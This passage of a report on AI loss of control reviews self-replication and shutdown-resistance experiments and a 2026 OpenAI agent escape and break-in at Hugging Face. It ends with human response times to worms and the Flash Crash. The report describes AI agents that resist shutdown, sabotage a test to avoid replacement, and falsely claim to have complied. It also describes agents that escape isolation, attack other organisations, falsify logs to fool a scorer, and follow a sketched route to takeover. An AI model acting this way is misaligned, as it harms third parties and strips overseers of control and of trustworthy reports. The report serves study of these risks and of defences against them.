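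But when Air and colleagues tested a larger Qwen model, its copies succeeded in only 9% of attempts on the second machine in a chain and 6% on the third. At 6%, a copy would need to attack about 17 machines to produce one successor on average. If copies could find fewer than that, their population would shrink.

Air and colleagues think that finding suitable computers is probably the main obstacle to an AI copying itself outside the laboratory. In their tests, they gave each agent the address of a computer with one simple weakness and no defences. The computer also had to have powerful chips, which few machines on the internet do. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever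 people work with AI. That is true, but defenders would also know to look in those places.

### Cheaper hardware

The shortage of suitable machines would matter much less if household devices could run a dangerous model. In October 2026, Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from copying themselves onto devices such as smart televisions and ovens (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The company said such an AI "would be challenging to shut down" (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices*).

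Anthropic made the tests behind its warning easier than the real task by simplifying them and removing some security steps, according to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process under these conditions. Reuters adds that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) struggled to finish it. These smaller models are the most likely to fit on cheap devices.

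In one experiment, Anthropic ran a small model across 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics object that the experiments didn't show self-replication because the model directing them ran elsewhere. The definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) supports the critics, because it requires an AI to install a complete working copy of itself, including its weights and software, without human supervision. The distinction also matters for shutdown, because if one model elsewhere directs all the devices, people can stop the system by switching that model off. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype virus built at a university that avoids this weakness by running AI on the computers it infects.

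### Whether models try to spread

AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as models became much better at it. In tests where models did try to copy themselves, researchers had usually given them a strong reason to. In one experiment cited by Air and colleagues, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

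AI agents can also spread software other than themselves. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents had conflicting goals for the same program. They attacked one another with malware that copied itself but not the model.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The interviewer Robert Wiblin summarises it as concluding that models now have the means, motive and opportunity to run small rogue deployments. This is more worrying than AISI's result, but a small deployment on a company's own machines is the easiest kind to remove once somebody finds it.

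### The maths problems and the off switch

The best-known test of shutdown resistance also comes from Palisade Research. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes it in detail. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems to solve. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

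An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 that allowing shutdown took priority over any other instruction, its rate fell to 2%. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a rise for Grok 4, from 93% to 97%, under stricter instructions. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the position of the instruction affects how often models resist in this experiment, which may explain the difference.

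Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in 2025 that unclear instructions explained much of the effect. The models had been told both to finish the maths problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When the DeepMind researchers told three models exactly how to comply and that shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. It didn't return when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

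This is good evidence that the original experiment didn't reveal a survival drive. It is weaker evidence against instrumental convergence, because a model that avoids shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing what that theory predicts. If the model's goal comes from a user's instruction, a clearer instruction can override it. Better wording might not be enough if training gave the model a goal that it carries from one task to the next, but the maths experiment provides no evidence of such a goal.

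Thorstad adds that the study used a single task in which resistance did no serious harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model. Thorstad therefore thinks the study offers little evidence that future AI will resist shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. That seems right, although it isn't reassuring that the most capable models resisted the most before they had clearer instructions.

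Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the wording matters. Fortune (2026) reports that another DeepMind team almost eliminated self-preserving sabotage by removing language that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Businesses rarely use such language. But a team from Berkeley and Santa Cruz also left it out and still found that some models protected other AIs from being shut down. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of an AI it had previously had positive interactions with.

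### Doubting the message

An agent may also have a good reason to ignore a shutdown message, because anyone could put a fake one in a file or database it reads. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a way to check whether a request came from their operator. They inserted shutdown requests with six wordings at ten points in recorded work, and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. Agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on software repairs, 1.4% on real conversations with programmers, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

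Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller test without the verification system and another in which they hid fake requests in the agents' data. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Didn't stop, with verification | Didn't stop, without verification | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
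| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 seemed fairly disobedient without verification, but it was also one of the hardest models to fool with fake shutdown requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped for both genuine and fake requests. Training agents to obey every shutdown message would therefore make them easy for an attacker to disable. Verification may not explain all of the improvement, because the same system also gave agents an explicit option to stop.

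Some agents carried on after confirming that a request to stop was genuine. In the conversations with programmers, 61% of the failures to comply came after such a check. The agents often gave unfinished work as their reason. A few responses were probably mistakes, since the agent agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone.

### The agent's own fate

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether agents resist for any reason besides completing their task. They placed 15 models in 142 scenarios where serving the user meant the agent would face shutdown, replacement, retraining or new restrictions. The agents tried to prevent or delay these outcomes in 26.4% of episodes, with rates by model ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents resisted most often, in 69% of episodes, when they had to give up access or compute.

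The researchers designed most scenarios to encourage resistance, so these rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use. The researchers also counted an agent as delaying if it handed the decision back to the user, though doing that may be sensible. Comparisons between similar scenarios are more useful than the rates.

In one experiment, an agent took a short knowledge test. It deliberately gave wrong answers 24% of the time when a good result meant that people would replace it and delete its weights, but only 5% of the time when the result didn't affect its future. In another experiment, a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. So agents sometimes act to avoid being replaced, and sometimes to protect other people or their work.

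Different remedies worked for the two reasons agents cited. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a temporary or limited restriction, episodes in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% to 3%, while episodes in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Making the task less likely to fail without the agent roughly halved the episodes in which agents cited the task, but had no effect on those in which they cited their own fate.

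Agents' statements about their compliance were also unreliable. In 35% of resistance cases, the agent promised to take the required step but never did. In another 9%, it claimed to have taken a step it hadn't. An operator who believed the agent might think the emergency was over, which would delay detection.

### Outside the laboratory

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". It rated the evidence for self-replication as "speculative", because the two studies it considered had conflicting results. These labels grade the quality of the evidence and aren't estimates of probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use.

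The newer replication test by Air and colleagues strengthens the evidence that AI can copy itself, but it has the same weakness. Uuk and colleagues suggest that responsible researchers may never be able to remove this weakness from tests of the most dangerous abilities. Nobody can safely release a self-replicating AI onto the internet to see how far it spreads. Air and colleagues stopped their chain after three new copies, and no defenders were trying to remove the copies, so the last step of METR's threat model remains largely untested.

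Shutdown tests are limited in a different way, because most of them measure only whether an agent obeys a request to shut down. An operator who controls the hardware can revoke the agent's access or cut its power without its agreement, so a 3.6% rate of non-compliance does not mean a 3.6% chance of losing control. Non-compliance matters most where people have no practical way to enforce the request, for example when the agent is running on a stranger's computer.

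Models also increasingly suspect that researchers are testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. However, suspicion doesn't seem to explain most of the resistance that Zhang and colleagues found. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced the rate of resistance only from 68% to 60%.

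## How long the rogue agents of 2026 ran before they were stopped

In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got past their restrictions and broke into another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The accident came close to being an experiment that would be too dangerous to run on purpose. A technical report by OpenAI gives the times of the main events to the minute. It is the best record so far of how long people take to notice a rogue AI, decide what to do about it and shut it down.

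*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that some observers called this the first real loss of control. It wasn't one by Bengio and colleagues' definition, because OpenAI regained control without enormous cost. It was probably a "deviation" on the scale Stix and colleagues proposed, but the reaction times are useful whichever label fits.

### From the first sign to the last copy

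The table gives the chronology, mostly from OpenAI's report, with times in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Responders trace it to a hacking test and judge that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have compromised an internal service, and take it offline |
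| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who is behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Another alarm sounds at 12:03, and responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
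| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and begins wider containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the main model's family |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Staff find another version from the same family still running, and shut it down |

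The alarm on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of the connection after its investigators found some stolen Hugging Face passwords and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, because the intruder had used them.

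### Where the time went

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see forbidden internet access, 26 May | Decisive alarm, 19 July | 54 days |
| Agents reach the internet after the restart, 8 July | Decisive alarm | 11.5 days |
| Decisive alarm | Responders begin stopping the tests | 5.5 hours |
| Decisive alarm | Wider containment, 20 July | About a day |
| Decisive alarm | Last known running copy, 29 July | 10 days |

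About 281 hours passed between the agents reaching the internet on 8 July and responders beginning to stop them. The alarm came after 276 of those hours, or 98%. Stopping every agent within a minute of the alarm would not have helped Hugging Face, which had ended the intrusion itself six days earlier. This matches the timing test's prediction that a better off switch barely helps when detection is slow.

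Slow detection may not explain the whole delay, though, because people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem long before 19 July. The company had 43 days to act before the agents reached the internet on 8 July if the sighting in May counts as detection, or 11 days if the alarm of 27 June does. Most of the delay would then be a failure of judgement, because people saw the signs and didn't recognise what they meant.

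On 27 June, the responders worked out which test had set off the alarm. This may have reassured them, since a hacking test is expected to produce signs of hacking. On 5 July, they took the compromised service offline and cancelled the agents' access to it. But the people leading the response didn't realise that agents in separate tests had been communicating with one another. They treated the problem as a faulty service, repaired the service and let the tests resume two days later. The agents were back on the internet within about a day.

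The timing test assumes that making a decision delays action but then leads to it. In this case, people decided fairly quickly to carry on, and no one considered stopping the agents again until another alarm sounded, so making the same decisions faster wouldn't have helped.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It is now writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must report to more senior people and who may pause a test. The kind of written threshold that Somani and colleagues found missing would probably have helped on 27 June, when the responders had most of the relevant facts but nothing obliged them to act.

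Once OpenAI took the problem seriously, its 5.5-hour response was quick by the standards of ordinary companies. *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech, 2026) describes the usual process, which can take days. Analysts check an alarm and declare an incident, but they often can't remove the intruder themselves, so other departments meet to discuss what to do. OpenAI's response was still slow compared with human attackers, who in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first computer they broke into to another one or to greater privileges. OpenAI took more than eleven times as long.

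### One more copy

OpenAI owned the machines, had the right to switch them off, and had mobilised the whole company. It still took ten days from the alarm to find the last known running version of the model family, and six of those days came after staff had reported everything shut down.

This version handled little traffic, which is probably why nobody had noticed it. There is no sign that it was hiding or doing any harm. But finding every copy can take much longer than switching off a known one. A company without a complete list of what it is running can't be sure that it has contained a hostile AI.

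These figures come almost entirely from OpenAI. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies the control of untrusted AI, independently investigated the agents' behaviour, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response from the investigation. The limited outside reporting is consistent with OpenAI's account. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July.

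### The victim's weekend

Hugging Face stopped the agents much sooner, although it had never heard of the test and didn't know what it was facing. The agents first obtained confidential data from its systems early on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates their last recorded action there to the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. The intrusion therefore lasted about 58 hours.

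The agents were still stopped far too late to prevent serious damage. Willison notes that they went from access to one part of Hugging Face's systems to administrator-level control of several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. They did 44% of their recorded work on the Saturday. A company that didn't check its alarms until Monday morning would have discovered the attack only after it was over.

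Several of Hugging Face's security systems detected unusual activity during the weekend, and an AI tool combined the signals into one finding, but the company didn't rate it serious enough to wake anyone in time. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* concludes that the most important measure is how long defenders take to become convinced that an attack is real. Recorded Future sells tools for this purpose, so it has a reason to say so, but OpenAI had the same problem on 27 June, when an alarm reached people who weren't convinced.

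Some of this is easy to fix. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The company also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimates that this took hours instead of days. The commercial models it first tried refused much of the work because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the team had to switch to an open-weight model on its own machines. Discovering this problem during an emergency takes time away from the response.

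### Cases that surfaced months later

In other cases, nobody seems to have stopped the agents. On 18 June, or 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

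OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff read the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

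It therefore took up to 55 days to detect the breach, another 29 to tell the victim and 5 more to confirm the problem. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds that OpenAI found the breach while reviewing older activity because of the Hugging Face incident. Without that incident, OpenAI might have found it much later or never. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. That wish is understandable, but the agency couldn't fix the vulnerability during the investigation because it didn't know about it.

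A group of independent researchers called the Nightingale Collective exposed another case on 4 September, about 16 weeks after it began. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents had made thousands of edits to a German wiki for software developers, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) puts the total at roughly 17,000 posts. By the time the researchers published the story, OpenAI had known about the activity for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had kept quiet because the case resembled others it had already disclosed.

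A few days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the same researchers had found more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had acted without permission. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

The problem extends beyond one company and one summer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Booth describes one at Anthropic, in which a model called Mythos gained unauthorised access. The company found out quickly because the model emailed a researcher, who was having lunch in a park, and announced what it had done.

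All these delays come from cases that somebody discovered. Any agent that misbehaved in June and is still undetected has already gone unnoticed for longer than any of them, so the average delay across all cases, known and unknown, is probably longer than the published record suggests.

### Cheating on a test

None of the agents in the Hugging Face incident seems to have been trying to survive. Hugging Face initially concluded that they wanted to steal the answers to their test, in a summary that Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents could already produce the answers and believed an automatic scorer would check whether they had obtained them honestly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer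 worked, so that they could fool it.

The scale surprised the investigators. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Activity died down after many of the runs ended on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine. So the attack may have faded partly because the agents ran out of time, not only because Hugging Face cut them off.

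Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a shorter summary under the same title, that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Some ended their own runs so that the others could see how the scorer reacted. An agent that valued its own survival would have been unlikely to do that. An employee of Hugging Face told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had only simulated its most destructive commands.

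The 11.5 days therefore measure how quickly people noticed agents that weren't particularly trying to hide. Agents that were trying might have stayed hidden for longer, and they might have used the time to copy themselves. In Air and colleagues' laboratory test, the whole chain of copies took about 1% of 11.5 days. A larger model copying itself across defended computers would have needed longer, but if it had failed, lack of time would not have been the reason.

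The next incident could last less than 11.5 days. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both changed how they handle alarms, and responders who have read about this incident are less likely to dismiss the next one as a normal test.

### Cotra's route to takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, came away much more worried than she had expected. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating was one agent editing a test or opening a file it wasn't supposed to see. In this incident, over a thousand agents cooperated for days on projects that no single agent could have finished. She judged the incident to be more than halfway from that earlier cheating to a full AI takeover, which would begin with the AI company itself.

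In Cotra's scenario, a group of agents sets up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company and weakens the systems meant to detect it. The company keeps training better models, and the group recruits them. As the company hands more of its work to AI, the group gradually gains control over its operations and the design of future models. By then, governments and armed forces may also depend on those models, which could allow the agents to seize power by force. In late August, Cotra thought leading agents would probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months, but she didn't predict a takeover by then.

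Parts of the record fit this story well. OpenAI noticed something wrong three times between May and early July, each time without understanding it. On 11 June, more than two weeks after the first sighting, it began training the highly persistent model responsible for most of the attack. Willison points out that this model could read messages that earlier agents had left for one another. Nobody planned this, and the earlier agents weren't recruiting anyone, but the newer, more capable model picked up their habits because people hadn't cleaned up in time.

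The agents also learned to falsify parts of the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although every example was a small test. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, but the falsified records could also mislead people who read them. This affects how quickly anyone could check an alarm, because the investigators had far too much material to read themselves. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, including one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Cotra doesn't believe the model misled them, but they couldn't be certain.

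Other parts of the record count against the scenario. The agents drew attention to themselves on 4 July, when their traffic overloaded a service and brought it down, which is how responders found the compromise. Once responders decided to stop the tests, they began doing so within hours. If an agent's goal is a good score, a hidden deployment is of little use to it after its test is over, so the premise that AIs gain from avoiding shutdown is weak here.

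Cotra can reply that the agents didn't always behave as if only their own scores mattered. Some gave up their chance of passing to help the group, and their projects outlasted individual runs. An agent that cares about the score also has a reason to hide from people if it expects them to check it, so agents could learn to conceal their activity from staff without any wish to survive. But they would need some lasting goal to keep a deployment going for months and draw new models into it. The incident provides only slight evidence of such a goal.

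"More than halfway" is a judgement, not a measurement, of how far the agents had come in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and the later steps might be much harder than the earlier ones. The events of July didn't test whether a group of agents could take control of a company from the people who run it, let alone of an army.

Cotra also fears that people may never get a clearer warning, since later agents could hide their actions better and companies could play down what they find. The evidence is mixed. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident within a day of making the connection and invited outsiders in, but it chose not to disclose the wiki case. The Medicare breach was discovered because OpenAI had kept searchable records, and the wiki case because outsiders could reconstruct deleted pages from the site's history. Past misbehaviour can still be discovered as long as the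 agents can't alter every record of it. In the transcripts they had, the investigators saw no agent succeed in rewriting the original logs.

### An ordinary isolation failure

Many security engineers see the same events as a familiar kind of accident. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that OpenAI took models trained to hack and persist, put them in an environment that wasn't built to hold hostile software, and then acted surprised when they got out. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they shared a service with internet access. Horatau also criticises the decision of 27 June and the July clean-up, which left behind what the agents needed to regain their access.

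SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* calls the escape "a classic containment failure". It says the methods were mundane but the agents' speed and autonomy were new, and advises readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until somebody corroborates it. That advice was reasonable in July, but Hugging Face's reconstruction and the independent investigation have since corroborated the attack, though not the details of OpenAI's response.

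This reading explains the Hugging Face incident very well. At every important step, people made a mistake that a careful organisation could have avoided. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited the safety of nuclear plants, told Booth that such plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, and that technology companies have a much lower standard of safety. If OpenAI had met the higher standard, its agents would probably have stayed where they were, even if they had been just as determined to cheat. Physical isolation also doesn't depend on anyone noticing an alarm, so it would have worked even on the weekend of 27 June.

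The reading is less convincing as a reason to expect that better security will be enough. OpenAI repaired the known weaknesses on 5 and 6 July, and the agents soon found a new way out. An OpenAI employee told Booth that it is impossible to patch everything a creative AI can do. Cotra told Axios that securing test environments alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. But both are talking mainly about patching software, and physical separation is harder to defeat than a patch. Stuxnet showed that it can be defeated, but it removes most of the routes an agent could use.

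A more serious limit is that companies can isolate only agents that don't need internet access. An agent taking a hacking test doesn't need it, but the agent that broke into the Medicare portal probably did, because it was doing online research, and so do most agents that people pay for. These agents are already online when something goes wrong, so they don't have to escape first. People can still restrict what such agents may do, but they also have to notice when one ignores the restrictions, which took OpenAI nearly eight weeks in the Medicare case.

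## What computer worms and market crashes show about human reaction time

OpenAI's agents ran for weeks mostly because people misread the signs. In some older emergencies, people recognised the danger within an hour and were still too late. The best records of these come from computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves between machines without human help, and from failures of automated trading and software updates. None of these systems was intelligent, but all of them acted faster than the people who had to stop them.

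### Slammer's ten minutes

The Slammer worm, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated its growth from traffic reaching networks they monitored. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all.

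Growing from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, so Slammer would have taken less than two and a half minutes at its initial pace. It took longer partly because its own traffic clogged the internet.

Network operators responded quickly by ordinary standards, and many were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This freed the capacity that infected machines were wasting, but it didn't limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine already had the worm. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms "need to be automatic". The machines that escaped infection were mainly those whose owners had installed a patch, a software update that Microsoft had released six months earlier to fix the flaw.

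Slammer overloaded networks, which led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, even though it carried no instructions to destroy anything. According to Moore, Paxson and colleagues' *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), it was unusually easy to block because it used a channel that carried little important traffic. If it had used the same channel as web pages, blocking it might have done more harm than the worm did.

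The worm was also very noisy. If it had stopped spreading after ten minutes and gone dormant, people might have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines. A rogue AI with hidden aims would be more like that hypothetical worm than the real one.

### A five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in the Flash Crash. A fund manager had started a computer program to sell a large number of E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, bought the contracts for nine minutes and then began selling too. Their sales increased the volume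 of trading, so the program sold faster.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trades for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange wouldn't carry them out (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). The safeguard was meant to prevent a cascade of automatic sales, each lowering the price and setting off more. Prices then stabilised and began to rise, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

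The program that had helped start the crash kept selling until 2:51, more than five minutes after the pause. So the pause broke the feedback loop without removing its cause, and nobody had to understand the cause first. Regulators took much longer to work out what had happened. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their preliminary findings to 18 May and their full findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

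The pause came exactly when the E-mini reached its lowest price of the day. This is good evidence that it helped, though we can't tell from a single crash whether prices would have recovered anyway. The pause also covered only one market, and a second shortage of buyers was developing in individual shares. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news moved the market.

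A five-second trading pause does little harm if an exchange triggers it by mistake, unlike a long shutdown of a power grid. The pause also relied on most traders wanting a working market and correcting their orders, so it is a better model for Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers than for a response to a hostile AI.

### The web address that stopped WannaCry

WannaCry was a worm that carried ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment to release them. It began spreading at about 9 am British time on 12 May 2017. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, including many in England's National Health Service (NHS).

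MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) is security researcher Marcus Hutchins's account of how he stopped the WannaCry worm. He came back from lunch at about 2:30 pm, obtained a copy of the worm and ran it on a test machine. It tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, so he registered the address to track the infections. WannaCry locked a computer's files only if that address failed to respond. Once the address responded, the worm neither locked files on newly infected machines nor spread from them.

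Hutchins didn't know this yet. He spent the next few hours keeping his servers running under the traffic. At about 6:23 pm he asked an employee to examine the worm's code, and the employee wrongly concluded that registering the address had caused the worm to lock everyone's files. Another researcher had just announced the opposite. Hutchins settled the question by running the worm twice, first with the address available and then with it blocked.

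People therefore took at least five and a half hours to stop WannaCry, and more than nine to realize they had succeeded. The National Audit Office dates the intervention to the evening, when people understood it, although it had taken effect earlier. An operator who believed the false report might have withdrawn the address and restarted the attack.

Hutchins suspects that the worm's authors meant the address as a way to detect researchers. Some test environments answer every web request, even for addresses that don't exist. A reply would suggest a test, and the worm would exit before anyone could study it. By registering the address, Hutchins made ordinary computers look like test environments too. Defenders can't count on a rogue AI having a similar flaw, even if it behaves differently when it suspects a test.

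Stopping the worm took some skill as well as luck. In *WannaCry* (2017), Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, rejects the idea that he was an accidental hero, because looking for unregistered addresses in malicious software was his job. He had registered several thousand in the previous year. The company also had to defend the address he registered for WannaCry against repeated attempts to overload it, because the worm would have resumed locking files if the address had gone offline. Kryptos Logic estimated that another two to three million machines caught the worm without losing their files.

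The NHS was slower to organise. It declared a major incident at 4 pm and set up central coordination at 6:45 pm, by which time Hutchins had registered the address. The health department had a plan for cyberattacks but had never tested it locally, so it wasn't clear who should lead. Some hospital trusts couldn't receive instructions by email because the worm had infected their systems or they had shut down their email as a precaution. Infected computers were unusable at 34 trusts, and another 46 reported disruption without being infected.

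Most of this was avoidable. NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had sent urgent warnings in March and April to install the patch, but the department had no formal way to check whether anyone had done so. The agency had inspected the computer security of 88 of the 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

### Conficker, contained but never removed

The Conficker worm began spreading in November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft released a patch for the flaw it used. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that about 3,000 infected computers an hour were trying to break into one research network at 6 pm on 20 November, and 115,000 an hour by 9 am the next day. Large-scale cooperation against the worm started about ten weeks later.

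Defenders could still achieve something after ten weeks because Conficker mostly waited for instructions. It joined infected computers into a botnet, a network that its author could control remotely. Each day the computers generated the same list of 250 web addresses and checked them for new instructions. The defenders had to block every address, because the author needed to control only one. Volunteers from Microsoft, antivirus companies, universities and the registries that manage web addresses worked out the lists in advance and blocked them all.

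Even if each block had a 99.99% chance of working, and the chances were independent, the defenders would have about a 2.5% chance of missing at least one address on any given day, and would almost certainly miss one over a year. They also needed the money and patience to keep going. A security company had tried the same method against an earlier botnet, Srizbi, but could afford to continue for only about two weeks, after which the attackers regained control.

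Conficker's author also fought back. The group announced its existence on 12 February 2009, and four days later a new version of the worm appeared that could receive updates without contacting the listed addresses. The next version raised the number of daily addresses from 250 to 50,000 and spread them across more than 100 countries' domains. The group had less than three weeks to persuade those countries to help. Most did, but two addresses went unblocked in March, and the author used them to upgrade part of the botnet. Some members suspected that the author was reading their mailing list, which by then had at least 300 people on it.

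The group kept the worm's author from controlling most of the botnet, but it did not get the infected computers cleaned. A year after the worm appeared, at least five million computers still had it. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million were still infected six years after the containment effort began, although the attackers had long since abandoned them. National centres set up to help people clean their computers had no visible effect. Infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running the outdated Windows XP.

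WannaCry has lasted too. Jeffrey's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers* reported more than half a million infected machines after 18 months, and Sophos' *WannaCry Aftershock* counted over 12,000 altered versions. Hutchins wrote in September 2026 that anyone who connects a new server to the internet will probably still see WannaCry infection attempts.

The defenders contained Conficker by Gruetzemacher's definition, though many copies survived. They did it by cutting the copies off from the person who controlled them, but this would achieve much less against copies of an AI that could decide what to do next without instructions.

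### An update that nobody could take back

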